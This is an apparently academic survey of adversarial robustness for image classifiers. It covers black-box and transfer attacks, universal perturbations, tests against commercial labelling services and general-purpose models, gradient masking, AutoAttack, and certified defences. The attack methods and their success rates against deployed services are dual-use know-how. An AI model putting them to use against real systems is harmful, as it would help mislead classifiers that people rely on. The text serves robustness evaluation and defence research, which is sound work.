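Random probes are informative at the boundary because about half of them land on each side. Each probe's label shows whether its direction leans towards the misclassified region or away from it. The lean is slight, since random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. If the boundary is flat, an estimate from 100 probes is about 82 degrees off the true normal, and one from 1,000 probes is about 66 degrees off. That is still much better than a random direction, which is as likely to point away from the misclassified region as into it.

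Around the original picture, the same probes would almost all return the original label. The chance that a probe of length δ crosses a flat boundary at distance m is at most

(2/c) · exp(−c²/2), where c = √(d − 2) · m/δ

and d is the number of pixel values. For the linear cat classifier, m is 1.80. Even with probes twice that long, c is 27.7 and the chance is below 10⁻¹⁶⁷. When every probe has the same label, φ − φ̄ is zero for all of them, and so is the estimate. This is why each round begins with a binary search. For a CIFAR-10 picture in ℓ2, about 18 halvings bring the point to within 1/55 of a probe's length from the boundary.

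Long searches in random directions reveal little about the margin either. In *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Song, Wang and Li (2019) moved images in random directions until the label changed or the search reached its limit. On MNIST, 79% of these searches found no other class. On CIFAR-10, only 7% found none, but 45% of all searches ended in the class "bird".

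Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks at fixed numbers of queries. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance for untargeted attacks on residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50.

| Data and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
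| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Some of these upper bounds on the margin are very loose. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median bound after 1,000 queries was more than eleven times as large as after 20,000, and the attack had still not converged at 25,000.

### Searching over patterns of signs

Some newer label-only attacks for the ℓ∞ norm search for a pattern of plus and minus signs instead of estimating a normal. They raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount, so the signs alone determine the direction. They flip the signs in one block of pixels, keep the change if it brings the boundary closer, and move on to smaller blocks. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two patterns at the same perturbation size. If only one changes the label, that one is better, so the attack doesn't need to measure the exact distance to the boundary.

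The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a smooth, low-frequency pattern. This pattern crosses ResNet-50's decision boundary at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with more than 0.3 for random noise. With the distance limited to 0.05, the attack succeeded on 66% of ImageNet images within 100 queries and 97.5% within 1,000, while ADBA reached 49.5% and 93.5%.

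In the same comparison, HopSkipJump succeeded on only about 21% of pictures, even with 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' own results, where the median ℓ∞ distance on an ImageNet residual network was 0.017 after the same number of queries, well inside the limit. Liu and colleagues may therefore have understated how well HopSkipJump works.

### When the model also returns scores

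Scores make the search easier because they change before the label does, so an attacker can learn from small changes to the original picture even when the label stays the same. An attacker can change one pixel value slightly, see how the scores respond, and estimate the gradient entry by entry. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a full estimate would take about 150,000 queries, so practical attacks use shortcuts. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes LocalSearch, which tries changes to a few pixels at a time and keeps the one that most lowers the original label's probability.

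Square Attack adds random coloured squares to an image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports a success rate of 99.8% for Square Attack on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.05, using an average of 401 queries.

### Perturbations that transfer between models

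An attacker can also avoid queries almost entirely by computing a perturbation on a local model and trying it on the target. A perturbation that fools both models is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), later work also found it between different kinds of learning algorithm.

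Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions fool a model on the same picture, and how many of these also fool a second model. They built sets of perpendicular directions that all point partly along the gradient of the loss. If the boundary is flat and a distance m away, a perturbation of length ε crosses it when the cosine of its angle with the gradient exceeds m/ε. About (ε/m)² perpendicular directions can meet this condition. For the cat classifier, with m = 1.80 and ε = 5, there are seven.

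Tramèr and colleagues' method therefore finds several directions even when the boundary is flat, whereas the search that Paiton and colleagues used would find only one. A high count from the first method shows that the perturbation is long compared with the margin, not that the boundary curves around the picture.

Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 5 on MNIST, about three times the average distance they measured from a picture to a neural network's boundary in an adversarial direction. On a simple network without convolutions, they found an average of 44.28 adversarial directions per picture, of which 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions, also of length 5, fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. For two convolutional networks, the type more often used for images, the corresponding counts were 15.18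 and 2.24. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes such counts as a good indicator of the adversarial region's size, though the directions do not span the whole region.

They also measured how far apart two models' boundaries are in a given direction. In the direction of an adversarial example for one neural network, that network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from that boundary. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore typically cross both, which may be why transfer rose so sharply when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations. The gaps were much larger when the adversarial example was made for a support vector machine.

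Two fragile models are not always fooled by the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every picture so that the product of their values was negative for 3s and positive for 7s, a pattern that a quadratic model can use but a linear model cannot. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one no longer transferred to the other.

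Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) computed perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The best method fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on 95.9% of pictures and a vision transformer, whose design is quite different, on 60.2%. When the perturbation had to make the model predict a chosen class, the rates fell to 28.6% and 3.4%.

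### One perturbation for many pictures

All the attacks above compute a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for finding a single perturbation v that changes the label of most pictures. The algorithm goes through a set of training pictures and adds v to each. If the label stays the same, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change that flips it, adds that change to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit if necessary. It repeats this until v flips the labels of enough pictures.

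When built from 10,000 training images and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels, these perturbations changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet images, depending on the network. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of labels on one network. Universal perturbations also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five others. These figures include changed labels on images the network had already misclassified.

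If the boundaries near different pictures faced unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to change labels. For most ImageNet pictures, that noise needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Universal perturbations with a length of only 2,000 changed 85% of labels on the network CaffeNet, while random noise of the same length changed 10%.

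Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many images and collected the normal to the decision boundary at the point nearest each one. Most of the normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A random perturbation of length 2,000 within the subspace's 100 main directions changed the labels of 38% of new images. Boundaries near unrelated images therefore tend to face similar directions.

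A universal perturbation is still about forty times as long as the typical margin, though it is hard to see. The margin is around 50, judging from the figure of 20,000 for random noise, which is roughly the margin multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values.

### Tests on deployed classifiers

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two models sold by Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the top label each model returned. For some images, the attack found perturbations as small as those for ordinary ImageNet networks, but most images needed a root-mean-square change of roughly 8 to 25 grey levels, which left slightly noticeable noise in some cases. They showed five examples per model and gave no overall success rate.

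Liu and colleagues tested four commercial labelling services on ImageNet pictures. The table shows results for the version of their attack that adapts to each picture. The ℓ∞ limits of 0.05 and 0.1 are about 13 and 26 grey levels. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Service | Success at 0.05 | Queries | Success at 0.1 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 100% | 20 | 100% | 16 |
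| Google Cloud Vision | 100% | 19 | 100% | 16 |
| Tencent | 75% | 20 | 97% | 16 |
| Baidu | 90% | 20 | 99% | 16 |

These services look more fragile than ResNet-50, on which the same attack with a limit of 0.05 succeeded for only 55% of pictures within 50 queries. Part of the difference may arise because a labelling service can choose among many overlapping tags, and swapping one for a near-synonym would change the top label and count as a success without being a serious mistake. The limits are also several times the median ℓ∞ distance of 0.007 that HopSkipJump reached on an ImageNet network with 20,000 queries. The results show that a few queries can find a fairly small change that succeeds, but they do not measure the services' margins.

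A local model can reduce the number of queries further. *DP-TRAE* (2025) starts from a perturbation computed on a model the attacker controls and refines it with a limited number of queries. On Baidu's service it succeeded on 92% of 50 pictures, often without using all its allowed queries. Perturbations computed on local models also work on general-purpose models without any queries to refine them. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* used three local networks to perturb pictures and tested how well five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, classified them. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 48% with the best method, but only to 75% with a standard method from 2018.

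The number of queries an attack needs determines whether it is practical. Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours, and 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes. An operator can also look for runs of similar images to detect attacks. A detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

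### Visible changes are different evidence

Some attacks on deployed systems do not limit the size of the change. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) designs a patch for a person to wear, and *VisualJevBench* (2026) adds text to pictures or rotates them before sending them to a commercial model. Such changes matter for security because they can cause an error without changing the correct answer.

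However, they reveal little about the margin. A patch that covers 1% of a 224-by-224 colour picture and changes every value there by half its range has an ℓ2 length of about 19, more than twenty times the median distance HopSkipJump found on ImageNet. A classifier could have a wide margin around every picture and still fail on a change of that size.

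## How far a measured distance can be trusted

If an attack changes a picture's label with a perturbation of length 0.8, the margin is at most 0.8. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label. If a certificate covers every perturbation shorter than 0.3, the margin is between 0.3 and 0.8. Both bounds can be correct and still be far from the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, explains that an attack may fail because it missed a better perturbation, and a certificate may fail because its bound is loose, even though the network is robust.

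### When the gradient gives no direction

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't lead an attack towards nearby adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that masking can make attacks fail without removing any of the perturbations that would fool the network.

Rescaling the linear cat classifier can make a gradient attack fail without changing the margin. The classifier's score for the cat is 1 and its ℓ2 margin is 1.80. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 200 raises the score to 200 and leaves the boundary in place. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is now about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so projected gradient descent that starts at the original picture never moves, however large its budget.

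Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. An attack on the usual loss left the network with 79.7% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, barely below its 81.3% accuracy on clean images. Other attacks lowered this to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running projected gradient descent made that attack's estimate much more accurate.

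Masking can also come from the design of a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

- A processing step may have no usable slope, such as one that rounds pixel values. The attacker runs the real step forwards, but uses a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient.
- The defence may change its input at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradients over many draws.
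- The defence may run a network many times in a row, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder attacks that use gradients to find perturbations. At the distances chosen in the original papers, its attacks cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the other to 55%.

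Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking: a single-step attack does better than an iterative one; an attack without gradients does better than one with them; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss; a larger budget does not raise the success rate; and an unlimited budget does not raise it to 100%. The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is sound, although researchers came to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

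### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2020 paper, combines four attacks that tend to fail in different circumstances. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it within the set distance.

1. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the allowed distance. At fixed checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
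2. The second uses the same search with a different loss, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This loss divides a difference between logits by another difference between logits, so multiplying all of them by 200 has no effect.
3. The third is the fast adaptive boundary attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. The fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries. It needs only the scores, so masked gradients cannot mislead it.

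This mixture of attacks helps most clearly on networks where one attack fails completely. On one CIFAR-10 network, the fast adaptive boundary attack changed no correct predictions, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. On another, the fast adaptive boundary attack left 89.5% of pictures correctly classified, and Square Attack left none. The paper that proposed this second network had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

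Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, and it became the standard one.

A defence can still withstand a fixed set of attacks but do worse against attacks adapted to it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that takes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, estimated with AutoAttack, was 61.8% at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The table shows how the estimate fell as they adapted projected gradient descent to the defence, using 100 test pictures.

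| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Perturbations computed on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| Different loss and more steps | 11.3% |

Keeping the better result of this attack and a second adapted one gave 10.9%. None of the techniques was new. The largest drop came from computing the perturbations on a copy of the classifier that used a plain average instead of the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions, then applying them to the real classifier.

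An existing check could have exposed the weakness earlier. The tester retrains the last layer of the network so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack being tested. An attack that misses these examples is too weak for that network. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this check in only 60% of cases.

A bug in an attack can also make the measured distance wrong. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues gave incorrect results because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original picture. An attack's distance can be trusted as an upper bound on the margin only if someone has checked the final picture against the original. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures and check them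 with a separate program.

### Scoring an attack against the best of a pool

For most networks nobody knows the true margin, so researchers can only score an attack by comparing it with other attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and gave each the same limit on forward and backward passes. It also keeps the shortest successful perturbation found during a run, because many implementations return only the last one. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors.

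Their score uses the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against the allowed perturbation size. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. For each picture, the benchmark takes the shortest distance that any attack in the pool found, and the curve drawn from these distances serves as the reference. Scionis and colleagues call this curve the attack frontier and the score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

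AOI = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on clean pictures, and ε₀ is the smallest perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from zero to ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier over the same range. An attack that matches the best result on every picture scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

The area is an average distance, with distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀ and pictures the network already gets wrong counted as zero. Suppose two attacks, P and Q, run on four correctly classified pictures and find the distances below. The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.9, so P's distance of 1.0 counts as 0.9.

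| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Area | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.550 | 0.93 |
| Attack Q | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.80 |
| Best of the two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 1 |

Now suppose we add a third attack to the pool, and it halves every distance in the bottom row. P's score drops from 0.93 to 0.33, although P has not changed. The frontier is only the best result of the attacks that have been tried, so an AOI of 99% does not mean that a distance is within 1% of the margin. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, they can all still score well.

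### Whole curves instead of one distance

Benchmarks usually compare networks at a single reference distance, such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The choice of this distance can decide which network wins. Suppose two networks classify the same four pictures correctly, with these margins:

- Network A: 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8
- Network B: 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.4

At a distance of 0.4, robust accuracy is 100% for A and 50% for B. At 0.9, it is 0% for A and still 50% for B. The curves cross at 0.7, where A falls from 50% to 25%. The median margin is 0.65 for both networks and the mean is slightly higher for B, so neither average shows that B has the two most fragile pictures.

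Scionis and colleagues measured whole curves for 30 networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Nearly all the networks were trained with adversarial training or related methods. The researchers used a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, with optional random restarts and targeted runs.

Running the whole pool on every network would take a lot of computation, so they built smaller ensembles limited to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly assigned more queries to whichever attack or variant gained the most AOI per added query. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

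They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack by AOI over the whole curve and by robust accuracy at the usual reference distance. The table gives the number of held-out networks, out of 13, on which each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | AOI, 4,000 queries | AOI, 12,000 queries | Reference distance, 4,000 queries | Reference distance, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
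| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The evidence for the ensembles is strongest in ℓ2. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble had an average AOI of 98.8%, compared with about 97.1% for AutoAttack, which used up to about 7,000 queries per image on these networks at the reference distance. With 12,000 queries, robust accuracy under the ensemble was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and almost five points lower on one ImageNet network.

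In ℓ∞, the ensemble with 12,000 queries wins or ties on most networks by AOI, but on only five at the reference distance, where AutoAttack is ahead by an average of 0.2 points. AutoAttack doesn't return a distance for each picture, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The comparison at the reference distance doesn't have this problem, but it suits AutoAttack, which was designed for a fixed distance.

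They also used AutoAttack to rank the networks at different perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks as the size changed. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable because the ranking at a tiny distance is almost the same as the ranking by clean accuracy. But the order also changed at larger distances. At the ℓ2 reference distance, one CIFAR-10 network led another by 70.3% to 58.9%, but the second led at larger distances and had a slightly larger area under its whole curve.

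Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by this area instead. They divide it by the area for a hypothetical network whose distance for each picture is the largest found on any tested network. This avoids having to choose a reference distance, but the ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first in ℓ∞ is 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A single area can also hide a group of very fragile pictures, as with networks A and B above.

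Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smallest ensemble to reject weak defences early. A new network can be rejected if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This doesn't prove that the established network is more robust, since its true curve may also be lower than measured. Proof would require a certified accuracy for one network that exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients.

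### Certificates from a limit on slope

A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If L is 1 in the ℓ2 norm, moving the picture by 0.3 moves the list of logits by at most 0.3. The difference between two logits can then change by at most √2 times as much, when one rises and the other falls equally. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

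score gap / (√2 · L).

With a score gap of 0.5 and L = 1, this distance is 0.354, or about 90/255. That is enough to certify the picture at an ℓ2 distance of 72/255 but not 108/255, both of which are commonly used.

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard in general, so certificates usually rely on the product of the layers' constants, which is at least L. Szegedy and colleagues obtained a product of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet. With that product, a score gap of 10 would certify a distance of only about 0.000009, far less than one grey level in a single pixel.

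The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose a first layer multiplies one input value by 10 and divides another by 10, and a second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers return the original input, so their true constant is 1. Using the product makes the certified distance 100 times smaller than it could be.

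Some networks avoid most of this loss by design. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build networks mostly from orthogonal layers, which preserve the distance between two inputs. Each of these layers has a constant of 1, so the product of their constants is also 1. Computing a certificate then takes a single forward pass.

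These certificates are valid only if the layers have the constants that the proof assumes. Lai and colleagues note that two earlier designs compute their orthogonal layers approximately. One truncates an infinite series, and the other uses an iterative method that can break down numerically. Either error can push a layer's constant above 1, which may make the stated distance too large.

### Certificates from random noise

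Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for most other methods. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. They add random Gaussian noise to a picture many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. Its label is certain not to change within an ℓ2 distance of

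R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

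For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the exact margin. When σ is 0.5, noise leaves the cat classifier's label unchanged with a probability of about 0.99985, which corresponds to 3.61 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 1.80, the same distance as before. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, no larger distance can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone. Other base classifiers with the same probabilities may be more robust after smoothing than the formula shows.

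The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier mislabels a tiny region right next to the picture, so its own margin is 0.01. Noise rarely lands in that region, so the probabilities barely change and R stays at 0.64. A smoothing certificate is therefore not a lower bound on the base classifier's margin, and it can't be combined with an attack on the base classifier to bound one distance from both sides.

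The probabilities also have to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p_A could still be slightly below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, the certified curve drops to zero at about 1.9, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label. The limited number of samples causes that drop, not the position of any boundary. More noise raises the limit but also makes the pictures harder to classify.

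### Exact and relaxed verification

Verification programs analyse the original network directly. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could be positive or negative under the allowed perturbations, an exact verifier has to consider both cases. Thirty such units give more than a billion combinations, although a good program can rule out most of them without checking each one.

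*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) writes these cases as yes-or-no variables in an optimisation problem. It was the first to determine the exact ℓ∞ robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers, and its verifier ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier program. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), some Reluplex searches timed out even on small MNIST networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

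Relaxed verification is faster because it replaces exact sets of values with simpler, larger ones. Interval bound propagation, for instance, computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, layer by layer. Suppose two units copy a pixel value that can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the score gap equals this result plus 0.1, it is always 0.1 and the label never changes. However, the computed lower bound on the gap is −0.1, so the verifier cannot certify the picture.

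### How wide the gap is

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves that the correct label holds within a set distance. It cannot exceed robust accuracy under attack if both are computed correctly. Papers on certified training now often report both, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does. Lai and colleagues measured both for one of their networks on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Each cell gives certified accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second.

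| Dataset | ℓ2 distance 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.9% / 76.1% | 55.3% / 69.7% | 40.4% / 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0% / 47.3% | 28.7% / 41.0% | 19.4% / 35.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.2% / 36.3% | 19.7% / 31.7% | 12.3% / 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows from 6 percentage points at the smallest distance to 22 at the largest. Certified accuracy is about 70% at 36/255, and accuracy under attack falls to the same level at 72/255, twice the distance. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack also falls to about 40% at roughly twice the distance that certified accuracy does.

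The gap can be much smaller in networks trained to suit a relaxed verifier. Lai and colleagues quote results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bound propagation. At an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, its certified accuracy was 35.3% and its accuracy under attack was 35.4%. This leaves almost no uncertainty, but the network classified only 48.9% of clean pictures correctly. A network trained for the smaller distance of 2/255 had 79.5% clean accuracy, 62.6% certified accuracy and 65.8% accuracy under attack.

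*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two distances for each sample, using smoothed models that predict a number instead of a class. On a task with rotated MNIST digits, projected gradient descent found distances that were on average 3.4 times the certified ones. This average covers 82 samples and excludes another 18 on which the attack failed within its search limit, so it may understate the gap. For two of the 82, the attack succeeded inside the certified distance, in one case at 0.39 times that distance. The paper attributes this to sampling error, which its 95% confidence level allows for.

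These comparisons don't show which of the two numbers is closer to the margin. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, computed exact distances for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, then ran seven attacks on the same pictures and kept the shortest distance for each picture. Depending on the setting, this distance averaged 2.04% to 4.65% longer than the exact one, and it predicted the exact one almost perfectly.

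If pooled attacks are as accurate on larger networks as on smaller ones, most of the twofold gap on CIFAR-10 comes from loose certificates, and the attack distance is the better estimate of the margin. But exact solvers cannot check this at that scale. Marro and Lombardi's networks also lacked the randomness and the unusual rule for combining predictions that made AutoAttack unreliable on the multi-resolution defence.

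## Why random noise misses a boundary that is close

Adding random noise to a picture many times and checking whether the label ever changes takes less computation than a minimum-norm attack. The label usually stays the same, even when the noise is several times longer than the perturbation an attack needs. This is largely because of geometry, and the effect is easy to calculate for a flat boundary.

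### A random direction barely leans towards the boundary

Suppose a picture lies a distance ε from a flat boundary. Moving it a distance t at an angle θ to the boundary's normal brings it t·cos θ closer, so it reaches the boundary at t = ε/cos θ.

A random direction in a space with D dimensions has components along D perpendicular axes, one of which is the normal, and their squares add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square is 1/D on average. The component along the normal is cos θ, so cos θ is typically about 1/√D in size, and the distance to the boundary along that direction is about √D·ε.

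For the linear cat classifier, ε is 1.80 and D is 3,072, so the typical distance to the boundary in a random direction is ε√D, or about 100. No two valid pictures are more than √D, or 55.4, apart, so most random directions leave the range of valid pictures long before they reach the boundary.

The factor √D gives only the scale, because cos θ varies from draw to draw, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√D. If the picture can move either way along a random line, about half of lines reach the cat's boundary within a distance of 148, about 32% within 100, about 5% within 50, and only about 3 in 100 million within 18, which is ten times the margin.

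*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same √D scaling, up to constant factors, for several kinds of noise. It assumes that a linear classifier's weights point in a random direction and extends the result to boundaries that are roughly flat near the picture.

### Letting the attacker choose within a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) study perturbations between pure noise and a full attack. They draw a random m-dimensional subspace and let the attacker pick the best direction inside it. They study the distance to the boundary in that direction, which is the directional margin for that subspace.

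If the boundary is flat, only the part of the normal that lies inside the subspace helps the attacker. Its squared length averages m/D, so the directional margin is about √(D/m) times the ordinary margin. For the cat classifier, this gives the following distances.

| Dimensions the attacker can use | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 31 (1% of all) | 18 |
| 307 (10%) | 5.7 |
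| 768 (25%) | 3.6 |
| 3,072 (all) | 1.8 |

An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one. On a picture with a very small margin, a perturbation of that length can still be invisible.

Fawzi and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers, with constants that depend on m and on how often the result may fail. In one setting they plot, the distance is within about 15% of the rule's value once m reaches 250. With a single random direction, the same setting allows a distance from 0.31 to 33 times that value.

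For curved boundaries they need a further condition. Let R be the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, measured where the boundary between two classes bends most. The condition is

ε/R ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/D),

where ζ is a constant close to 1 when m is large. The reason for the factor m/D is that a perturbation inside a small random subspace travels mostly sideways, along the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a surface of radius R bends by about s²/2R. Here s is about √(D/m)·ε, so the bend is small compared with ε only if ε/R is small compared with m/D.

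When the attacker can use 10% of the dimensions, R must be roughly 50 to 65 times the margin. For the result to hold 80% of the time with a single random direction, ζ is about 1,100 and R must be about 17 million times the margin. The theorem therefore covers pure noise only when the boundary is practically flat.

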